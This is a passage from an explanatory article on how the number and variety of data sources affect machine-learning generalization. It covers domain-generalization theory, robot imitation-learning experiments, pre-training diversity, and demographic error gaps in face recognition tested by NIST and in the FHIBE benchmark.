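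The formula is exact for estimating an average if the sources are a random sample and contribute equal numbers of images. It is only a guide for training, because a model learns from many features of an image and each has its own ρ. A deer's posture may vary almost as much at one camera as across all of them, but the background hardly varies at one camera, so no single effective sample size describes both. Experiments that add sources while keeping the number of images fixed are better evidence about training.

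### How many sources are enough

A model can have a low average error and still fail completely at some sources. A classifier that is always right at three quarters of its sources and always wrong at the rest has an average error of 25%. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, use this example to motivate a stricter goal of acceptable error at nearly every source, including those that supplied no training data.

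This setup assumes a family of possible sources, each with some probability of being chosen. A team draws k sources at random, collects labelled images from each, and picks a classifier from a set of candidates, such as all possible settings of one network's weights. The team fixes a tolerable error τ, say 30%, and a share γ of sources where it will accept failure, say 5%. It succeeds if its classifier has an error of at most τ on all but a share γ of the sources. The domain sample complexity is the smallest k that makes success likely, whatever the probabilities of the sources. Ordinary sample complexity is the equivalent count of images from a single source.

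The theory requires at least one candidate whose error is below τ by some margin α at every source. It makes no other assumption about how the sources are related.

To choose a classifier, the team finds each candidate's highest error across the k training sources and picks the candidate for which that error is lowest. Training on all the images pooled together can pick the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate has 30% error at every source, and another has 0% at half the sources and 50% at the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it exceeds the 30% limit at half the sources.

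### The domain shattering dimension

The number of sources the team needs depends on how freely the candidate models can do well at some sources and badly at others. Dwork and colleagues measure this freedom with the domain shattering dimension. A candidate passes at a source if its error there is below τ − α, and fails if its error is above τ. The candidates shatter a set of sources if, for each combination of passes and failures across those sources, some candidate has that combination. The dimension is the size of the largest set they can shatter.

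With τ = 30% and α = 10 percentage points, a pass is an error below 20% and a failure is one above 30%. Four candidates are enough to shatter two cameras:

| Candidate | Error at camera A | Error at camera B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |

A team with data from camera A alone cannot tell candidate 1 from candidate 2, so knowing that a classifier passes at A provides no information about whether it works at B. If the team moves camera B right next to camera A, the two cameras film nearly the same scene, and any classifier that works at one works at the other. This rules out candidates 2 and 3, so the dimension falls from 2 to 1.

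Write g for the dimension. Dwork and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability δ of an unlucky draw, the share of the family where the chosen classifier exceeds τ is at most of the order of

[g × (log k)² + log(1/δ)] / k

Ignoring the logarithms, this is g/k, so halving the share of failures takes roughly twice as many sources. They also prove a lower bound of order g/k, for a slightly stricter error threshold and a family with a few sources added. So in general, no other way of choosing a classifier would work with far fewer sources.

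They then relate g to the VC dimension, d, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of images that the candidates can label in every possible way. A rule that labels an image positive if its brightness exceeds some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, since no cut-off makes a darker image positive and a brighter one negative. The shattering dimension g is at most of order

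d × log(1/α)

and there are cases where it is that large. Any class that can learn from a finite number of images at one source can therefore also learn from a finite number of sources. The margin has little influence. Reducing it from 10 percentage points to 1 only doubles log(1/α).

This bound does not help in planning for a modern network. The VC dimension of a large network can be in the millions, the constants are unspecified, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that g is generally difficult to compute. But g can be far smaller than the bound if the sources are alike. Suppose each candidate's error at any source is within α/2 of its error at one reference source. If α is 10 percentage points, a candidate with an error below 20% at one camera must have an error below 25% at the reference and below 30% everywhere else. No candidate can then pass at one source and fail at another, so g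 is at most 1 and a single source is enough. If the sources form r groups of this kind, g is at most r. Two hundred similar cameras along one road may therefore count as a single group.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this. It studies predictors that output a set of possible labels, and shows that for linear classifiers with two or more features, the candidates can shatter an unlimited number of sources unless the sources are restricted. But its definition has no margin, so a source can count as a failure by an arbitrarily small amount. In the proof, the gap between passing and failing roughly halves with every source added, which is compatible with a bound that grows as log(1/α). The number becomes finite again if a margin is required or if the sources are restricted, for example by assuming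 that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution whose shape, apart from its scale, is the same in every source.

### Trading sources against images per source

Each source must also supply enough images. Dwork and colleagues need on the order of (d + log(k/δ))/ε² images from each training source to estimate every candidate's error at every source to within ε. This number rises with k, though slowly, because more estimates must be accurate at once.

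In Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, the number of images per source falls as sources are added. The difference is that Zheng looks at an average over sources, where chance errors partly cancel. The main result limits a model's excess loss, meaning how much its training loss exceeds that of the best classifier for each source, averaged over the k training sources:

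excess loss ≤ √(A / (k × m)) + B/m

Here A depends on the range of the loss and the confidence required, and B mainly on the flexibility of the class and how clear-cut the labels are. The first term depends on the total number of images. The second depends only on the number per source, so images from other sources do nothing to reduce it. For a target excess loss t, Zheng derives the criterion

m ≥ A / (2t²k) + B/t

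Doubling the number of sources halves the first part. The second part, B/t, remains however many sources there are.

The direction of these inequalities matters. The first is an upper limit on excess loss, and a model may do better than its limit, so it does not follow that a team must have this many images to reach t. The criterion makes sense only as a condition for the limit itself to be as low as t. Even then it is necessary but not sufficient, because Zheng simplified it by dropping a positive term. With the constants from one of Zheng's illustrations (A = 18.4, B = 5 and t = 0.05), the difference is about twofold when there are few sources:

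| Sources | Images per source, Zheng's criterion | Images per source, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,784 | 7,567 |
| 10 | 468 | 926 |
| 100 | 137 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 131 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 |

A more serious problem is that one step of the proof requires a single model trained on all the sources to have an average training loss no higher than that of k separate classifiers, each fitted to its own source. Normally the single model's loss is at least as high, because each separate classifier has the lowest possible training loss on its own source. The step is therefore valid only if the same classifier is best on every source. The two eye clinics with different referral thresholds, described in the first section, are a counterexample.

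Zheng also ran no experiments. The result suggests a plausible shape for the trade-off, a steep fall to a minimum above zero, but the numbers in the table are not suitable for planning a dataset.

The minimum also depends on the goal. Another bound in the same paper compares a model's average loss in training with its expected average loss on the same sources. It depends only on the total, k × m, so one image per source would do if there were enough sources. This agrees with the effective sample size, which for a fixed total is highest when every image comes from a different source. The minimum appears when the aim is to match the best classifier at each source, because identifying that classifier takes a certain number of images from the source itself. (In practice, adding a source also costs more than adding an image, which affects how a team should divide its budget.)

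### When new sites are not a random draw

Dwork and colleagues' guarantee applies to new sources drawn from the same distribution as the training sources. A team could meet this condition by listing every site where it will use the deer detector and choosing the training sites from that list at random. If 5% of the listed sites get heavy snow, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 random sites will include none of them, and a 4.6% chance that 60 will include none. But if the team picks only sites within an hour's drive of its office, where it never snows, its training data will include no snow however many sites it picks.

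The effective sample size has the same limitation. A hundred cameras in one valley may give a precise estimate for that valley, but the formula does not cover the next valley. Zheng's bound for new sources adds a term for how much they differ statistically from the training sources, and increasing k or m does not by itself reduce that term.

Dwork and colleagues wanted to know how research at well-funded flagship hospitals could benefit remote communities with no access to them. Flagship hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, and if remote clinics had no chance of selection, the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Even with a fair draw, the theorem allows failure at a share γ of sources, and remote clinics could make up that entire share.

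## Experiments that vary the amount and the variety of data separately

To test whether an image from a new source is more useful than another image from an old one, researchers have to vary the number of sources while keeping the total number of images fixed. Ordinary datasets rarely allow this, because a team that visits more sites usually collects more images too. One of the most thorough attempts comes from robotics.

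### Robots trained in up to 32 environments

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task many times, and a model learns to produce the same movements from camera images. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran the trained models more than 15,000 times on real robots. Most of the experiments used two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

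To study the effect of the number of environments, the researchers recorded the same object in 32 environments, with 120 demonstrations in each. About 3,400 demonstrations per task were usable. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments, using all the demonstrations from each one, then half, then a quarter, and so on down to 1/32. Each model had five attempts in each of eight environments absent from its training data. A tester scored every step of the task, and the total was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To limit bias, the tester ran competing models in random order from identical starting positions.

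Scores rose with the number of environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each environment instead of half made almost no difference. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = β × M^α

where M is the number of training environments and α is negative. This has the same form as the curve for images in the previous section, but with sources in place of images. Demonstrations showed no clear power law. Scores improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

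Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 objects in one place, and then with 32 environments that each had its own object. New objects were easier than new environments, and eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8. When environments and objects both varied, performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or 50 per environment. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made a negligible difference with 16.

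They therefore recommend visiting as many environments as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. With 32 environments, this produced the following results in eight new ones, with new objects:

| Task | Average success | Standard deviation across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Place a mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Fold a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
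| Unplug a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

The last two tasks were not used to develop the recipe, and four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. The standard deviations are large, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time on average may do much worse in a particular kitchen.

Lin and colleagues' summary of their findings, "diversity is all you need", goes too far, because their models also relied on a vision network pre-trained on other images. With the same demonstrations, the pouring model scored 0.90 with this pre-training and 0.03 without it. The power law is also uncertain outside the range they tested. It predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 environments to reach a score of 0.99, about 37 times as many as the 32 that gave 0.933. They have not tested this prediction, which assumes that the error has no floor because six data points were too few to justify fitting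 a floor. The study covers only four tasks and one learning method.

### Later experiments with robots

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested variety in pre-training data. They took three sets of equal size from more than a million recordings of one type of robot. The first covered only a tenth of the scenes, the second covered only a tenth of the tasks, chosen for their relevance to the final tests, and the third contained a tenth of the recordings from every task. After the same further training, the models' average scores on four household jobs, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich, were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively.

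The third set did best even though only 59.2% of its recordings showed the skills that the tests required, compared with 71.1% in the set chosen for relevance. With new objects and surroundings, it led the set with few scenes by 0.13 and the set with few tasks by 0.08, so having few scenes did more harm than having few tasks.

Increasing the pre-training data from 100,000 to a million recordings, while keeping the variety the same, also raised the average score, from 0.47 to 0.58. This gain of 0.11 was slightly smaller than the 0.13 gained by spreading a fixed number of recordings across all the scenes.

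Two other kinds of variety were less useful, and one of them was variety in the type of robot. A model pre-trained on one type of robot scored 0.43 on a different physical robot, compared with 0.38 for a model pre-trained on many types. The uncertainties are nearly as large as the gap, and the two datasets differed in how carefully people had recorded them. But the result suggests that a training set does not need to include many types of robot.

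Variety among the human demonstrators was harmful because people make the same movement at different speeds, so almost identical images come with different correct answers. When Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they gained from 2.5 times the pre-training data. This problem is more like the two eye clinics labeling the same photograph differently than like an unfamiliar background.

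More demonstrations can still help when the task is difficult and the environment doesn't change. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole and found that failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the demonstrations removes about 39% of failures with 10 mm of clearance, but only 12% with 4 mm. They estimate that below about 2.4 mm this system could not learn the task from any number of demonstrations, although better equipment, such as a wrist camera, lowers that limit.

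These results are consistent with the power law in environments, because Xu and colleagues tested precision in a setting the model had been trained in. But they show that 50 demonstrations per environment is not the right number for every task, and Lin and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more. Some tasks need fewer. In *RoboManipBaselines*, a 2025 comparison of three learning methods on five simulated tasks, success often did not rise steadily with more recordings, and sometimes fell.

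### Variety among pre-training images

Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that the quantity of pre-training images mattered most, mentioned in the first section, seems to point the other way. They pre-trained networks on parts of ImageNet and then trained them to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on new cameras than its score on familiar cameras would predict.

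With the pre-training set fixed at either 60,000 or 300,000 images, using four times as many classes gave the same robustness as using four times as many images per class. Drawing each broad class from 4 narrower classes instead of 12 made no difference either. Robustness did depend on the total number of images. Pre-training on 5,000 images was about as good as no pre-training, while 25,000 gave a clear improvement.

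However, using more classes does not necessarily mean using more sources. Madan, Li and colleagues point out in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* that datasets like ImageNet contain a single snapshot from each of millions of scenes. If so, 60,000 ImageNet images show close to 60,000 scenes, whether they belong to 100 classes or 400, and the experiment varied the number of classes while barely changing the number of scenes. It also kept the second stage of training the same, so every model learned about animals from the same set of wildlife cameras. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a team should add cameras or take more frames from the ones it has.

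Ramanujan and colleagues note that a change can lower a model's average performance without affecting its effective robustness, so models with equal effective robustness can differ in accuracy. They also note that pre-training doesn't produce effective robustness on some datasets, such as satellite images.

Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, compared a smaller, more relevant collection with a much larger general one. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. One network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images and another on 98 million images from a general collection called YFCC100M. To equalize the computing cost, each network processed 98 million images in total, so the first saw every picture about 77 times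 and the second saw each one once. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs. For one common network and training method, the accuracies were:

| Task | 1.28 million ImageNet images | 98 million general images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.9% | 60.4% |
| Cars | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Flowers | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| Pets | 82.6% | 66.3% |
| Food | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Places | 49.5% | 50.7% |

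The smaller collection, ImageNet, did better on every task except recognizing places. Hammoud and colleagues also measured the statistical distance between each collection and each task's images. ImageNet was closer for every task except places, which supports their explanation that similarity to the final task mattered more than size.

In this study, "diversity" means the number of distinct images, so the results are mainly evidence about quantity. Training on more distinct images helped even with the same amount of computation, when the images came from the right distribution. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.1% with 128,000 ImageNet images to 65.9% with all 1.28 million.

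The fixed amount of computing may also have put the larger collection at a disadvantage, because a single pass through 98 million images might not be enough. When Hammoud and colleagues tripled the computing, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 71.4% with the full ImageNet set but fell slightly with a tenth of it, so larger sets may need more computing to be useful.

### Matching variety to the expected change

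Madan and colleagues built a training set with few three-dimensional scenes and many variations of each, which looks like the reverse of visiting 32 environments. They modeled it on the experience of babies, who see a few places over and over, in changing light and from many angles. The training set improved performance under new lighting, materials and viewpoints by up to 18%, with a thousandth of the training data.

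Madan and colleagues' tests changed the same properties that the training set varied, so the result doesn't show that a few scenes would prepare a model for new kinds of scene. Some of the gain may also come from the network, which they designed to take advantage of such data. The number of places is only one kind of variety, and a model for a camera that will stay in one room may benefit more from recordings at different times of day than from recordings in other rooms.

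A driving study shows how uneven the benefits can be. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained a simulated car to steer from camera images under one, two or three sets of conditions. The first was a rural road on a dry summer day, the second the same kind of road at night, and the third an urban road by day. Each figure below is the percentage score for driving without an early failure:

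| Test condition | Rural day | Rural day and night | Rural day and night, urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Rural, autumn day | 96.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Rural, winter day with snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Urban, summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | (in training) |
| Urban, summer day with rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |

Adding rural night driving raised the score on urban roads by day, perhaps because it made the model less dependent on one kind of lighting, but it did not raise the score on urban roads in the rain. Adding urban roads in dry weather raised that score from 78.7 to 93.1 but lowered the score in rural snow by five points.

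With 100 simulated runs per condition, falls of two or three points could be due to chance, and even the rise from 60.6 to 70.1 is not certain. Mallak and Maalouf tested only in simulation and left many combinations untested. They suggest that the falls occur because a model of limited capacity has to fit several distributions at once.

They report that increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14 raised average success in unseen conditions by 11.8 percentage points, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. With summer drives in both cases, success rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Changing the season of the 5 drives from spring to summer made a larger difference, raising success by 7.0 points from 45.4%. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, nearly as much as 5 summer drives.

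### When more data raises the error

Adding training images can make a model perform worse in conditions far from those in its training data. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell birds from cats in pictures that were upright or rotated by 60 degrees, then tested them at other angles. As the training set grew, error fell at angles near those in training, but at larger angles it fell at first and then rose. They saw the same pattern when they trained on sharp and slightly blurred pictures and tested on very blurred ones.

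Other kinds of shift gave different curves. Error fell steadily when a network was trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. In some tests across artistic styles, error barely fell and stayed high.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising curves to overfitting to the training rotations or blur levels. Similarly, in the experiment described earlier, copies of the most common images made a network more vulnerable to a false cue. Zhang and colleagues used images only 32 pixels wide and a task with two classes, so a team can't use their results to predict the size at which its own dataset would become harmful.

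In their theory, performance in training gives a useful limit on the error on new data if the new distribution is a weighted mixture of the training sources. Otherwise the limit is looser, because it has to include the distance between the new data and any such mixture. For example, if a detector is trained on frames from clear days and clear nights, the tighter limit still applies when the proportion of night frames changes from 10% to 70%. It doesn't apply to frames with snow, because no mixture of the training sources contains any.

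Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing training images that differ strongly from one another. This worked better than the ordinary approach, particularly with large training sets, which suggests that selecting images can recover some of what is lost by collecting them indiscriminately.

### Whether a training algorithm can replace varied data

Varied data is expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for training methods that get more out of a few sources. Standard training ignores which source each image came from, but domain generalization algorithms use this information. Some give more weight to the source with the highest error, and others encourage the network to learn features that look the same in every source. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every source.

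*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with standard training on seven datasets. The researchers held out one source at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same search for good settings. They trained 45,900 networks for the comparison and released it as a test suite called DomainBed. No algorithm beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average. In the main comparison, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative 67.2%.

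Their version of standard training also beat previously published results. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (cropping, flipping or recolouring training images). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a 2026 benchmark study, likewise attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

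One of the seven datasets shows why these algorithms are hard to use. It contains handwritten digits with an artificial colour cue that becomes misleading in the hidden source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using only the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0%. When they chose them using labelled images from the hidden source, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM could reduce the influence of the misleading cue, but the researchers needed data from the hidden source to find the right settings.

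Results since then are somewhat better for the algorithms. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports four-dataset averages of 59.8% for standard training, 52.2% for IRM, and 61.9% for a newer method called SAGM. Standard training with a more modern network also averaged 61.9%, but that network did worse on wildlife photographs, scoring 42.0% compared with 47.2% for the old one.

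The largest gain is in medical imaging, where *PhaseAT* (2026) reports 85.7% accuracy on tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, compared with 77.9% for standard training. The method trains a model to give stable outputs when part of each image's frequency information changes, which in effect adds artificial variety. This can work well if images from different hospitals differ in the same way, as slides stained and scanned in different laboratories plausibly do. On several of the paper's benchmarks, the advantage was smaller when the training data already came from several sources.

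Pre-training can also reduce how much a new training method improves on standard training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points when most of the network was frozen. When the whole network was trained, its method scored 95.0% in a test on photographs, and standard training scored 95.1%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that the advantage of its method tended to shrink as the pre-trained model got larger.

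None of these methods would help if the deer appeared with a fence at every training site, because comparing the sites would not show that the fence is irrelevant. A developer who knows this from a source other than the training set can blur or replace the background.

### Which kinds of variety helped

Variety helped most when it changed the images as deployment would, without changing the correct answer. New rooms helped robots that would work in other rooms, and urban roads helped a car that would drive through a city in the rain. Differences in speed between human demonstrators changed the correct answer, so the model had to learn from contradictory examples.

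Quantity mattered more in two situations. In the first, the training data already included the test conditions but the task was difficult, as with the peg and the hole. In the second, nearly every image came from its own scene, as in ImageNet, where adding images also adds scenes.

Neither situation gives a team with fixed cameras a reason to keep recording at the same sites once performance there has levelled off. The robot experiments suggest that the team could train a model on half the data from each site and test it in new places. If it does about as well there as a model trained on all the data, the team could spend its remaining budget on new sites.

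## People missing from the training data

Each person in a dataset is a source, just as each camera or hospital is. A thousand photographs of one woman show her face in many poses and lighting conditions, but provide little information about how faces vary between people. A model can therefore do worse on a group because its training data included few people from that group, even if it had many photographs of each. Most measurements of this problem come from face recognition, where errors are easy to define and government agencies run large tests.

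### Fewer people, less separation

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest way to train a face matcher. Developers show a neural network two photographs at a time. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the similarity score if both photographs show the same person and to lower it if they show different people.

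Suppose a training set of 10,000 people has 9,500 from group A and 500 from group B. Group A has 19 times as many people but about 360 times as many possible pairs within it, because k people can form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. That makes about 45 million pairs within group A and 125,000 within group B. If the developer draws pairs of people at random, only one pair in 400 consists of two people from group B.

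Nearly a tenth of the pairs combine someone from A with someone from B. The network can learn to give those pairs low scores from whatever distinguishes the two groups in general, such as skin tone, which is no help in telling two members of group B apart. Taking more photographs of the same 500 people adds no new pairs of people either. The features that the network learns may therefore separate members of group B less well, so that two strangers from group B get a higher similarity score than two strangers from group A. (Modern training methods don't simply draw pairs at random, so the ratio of 360 is only an illustration.)

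### One threshold for two groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the two errors that these algorithms can make when comparing photographs. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the operating threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a false non-match.

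The following invented scores come from 1,000 comparisons of each kind in each group:

| Similarity score | Group A, different people | Group A, same person | Group B, different people | Group B, same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 999 | 50 | 990 | 30 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 1 | 100 | 9 | 120 |
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 850 | 1 | 850 |

At a threshold of 0.6, group B's false match rate is 1%, ten times group A's 0.1%, but its false non-match rate is lower, at 3% compared with 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for everyone reduces group B's false match rate to 0.1%, but 15% of same-person comparisons then fail in each group.

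Separate thresholds would partly solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.7 for group B, both groups have a false match rate of 0.1%, but group B's false non-match rate is 15%, three times group A's. This gap remains because group B's same-person and different-person scores overlap more. If the only difference had been that group B's scores were all higher by the same amount, separate thresholds would have removed the gap completely.

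A system usually applies one threshold to everyone because, as NIST points out, it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. NIST suggests setting the threshold based on the group with the most false positives. This protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

### Why small rates matter in large searches

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but many systems compare each face with a whole gallery of stored faces. If the gallery holds N people and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

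1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

which is close to N times the false match rate when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from NIST, gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At one false match per million comparisons, it gets about five false alarms a day.

The number of false alarms for each group also depends on who is in the gallery. In an example from NIST, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 180 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone. Women have far more false alarms even though they make up only a fifth of the gallery. (Some search algorithms don't compare the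 face with every gallery entry separately, and the formula doesn't work for them.)

### From *Gender Shades* to the 2026 results

Public concern about these gaps grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two existing face benchmarks, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so an average score on either would have hidden much of the problem. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the products it tested are obsolete and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing them.

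In 2019, NIST reported that false match rates in face recognition differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. False match rates were higher for women, East Asian and African people, the old, and the very young, with large differences between algorithms.

Average accuracy has improved greatly since then. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. According to his summary of the technology as of June 2026, a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the images are unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. The exceptions he lists include demographics, twins, attacks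 and covered faces.

The same presentation gives false match rates at a single threshold for one algorithm from March 2023. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. These figures describe one algorithm that is now three years old, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between groups had persisted in NIST's latest results.

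Algorithms differ greatly in how much their error rates vary between groups. NIST searched for people from eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth, in a gallery of border-crossing photographs. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false positives as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as many. With another algorithm, the increase was at most threefold, so gaps as large as 200-fold are avoidable.

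Part of that gap came from the gallery, which held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. More people of the same group in a gallery means more chances of a false match. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that group lowers the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19 to about 50. The algorithm was therefore roughly as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, though the raw rates for the two groups differed about tenfold.

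### British tests of a police database

British police search custody photographs in the Police National Database for people in images from crime scenes. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm, and the results became public in December 2025. At a low threshold, the share of searches that wrongly returned someone, when the person was not in the database, was:

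| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people as a whole is misleading, because the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. Even so, the rate for Black men was ten times the rate for white people. A test that reported results by ethnicity or by sex, but not by both together, would not have shown how high the rate was for Black women.

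*The Guardian* reported that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce this disparity. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision. The invented table shows the same trade-off, where a higher threshold protected group B but rejected more genuine matches. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

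How people use a face recognition match affects the harm it does. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In one case, police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face and arrested a man without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. A better training set might not have prevented this, because no algorithm could be expected to identify someone reliably from such a picture.

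### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

Face matching is one of many tasks in which a model has to deal with unfamiliar people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews et al., 2025) introduces the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which tests models on many of them. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, all of whom consented. The Sony AI team paid outside companies to recruit participants, who sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones. The companies delivered 28,703 images, and the team kept about a third.

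Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess them from the pictures. They also described their hairstyle, pose and surroundings, while annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing. The photographs were taken with 785 camera models. Almost 45% of the photographs came from Africa and another 41% from Asia and Oceania, regions that supply a small share of most older datasets.

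The benchmark also has gaps. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony asked for roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and too few older ones. Participants had to pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas, could not take part. The licence also forbids using the dataset to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

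Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks:

- detecting faces and detecting whole people
- outlining people and labelling the parts of a face (face parsing)
- locating joints and other body points
- deciding whether two photographs show the same person
- reconstructing faces and sharpening low-resolution ones

They also tested two general-purpose vision-language models. Splitting the dataset by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone at once produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. Because so many groups are small, they looked for the best and worst results only among groups with at least ten people, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

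Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied from model to model. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry. (Here "men" and "women" refer to people who gave their pronouns as he/him and she/her.)

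The detailed annotations allowed Xiang and colleagues to look for visible features that accounted for the gaps:

| Task | Who had more errors | Feature linked to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Men | No visible hair, often because of baldness |
| Face parsing | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |
| Face verification | Women | More varied hairstyles |
| Person detection | People with lighter skin | Parts of the body hidden from view |

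The person detection result is the opposite of the result on FACET, an older benchmark, where performance was better for lighter skin. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images with most of the body visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones. The opposite results may therefore be due more to how people were posed and photographed than to skin tone.

These are statistical associations, and an unmeasured feature could explain some of them, but they are still useful to a developer. If varied hairstyles cause the errors in face verification, adding more women to the training set will help only if it also adds more changes of hairstyle. Several photographs of each woman with different hair might help more.

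One of the vision-language models, CLIP, also seemed to use people as a shortcut when identifying the kind of scene in a photograph. Covering the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones, which suggests that it treated a person as evidence of an outdoor scene. The effect was particularly strong for people of African ancestry.

FHIBE probably understates how often models fail in ordinary use. Its subjects are mostly close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, and on many tasks models scored better on it than on web images.

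### Whether missing people cause the gaps

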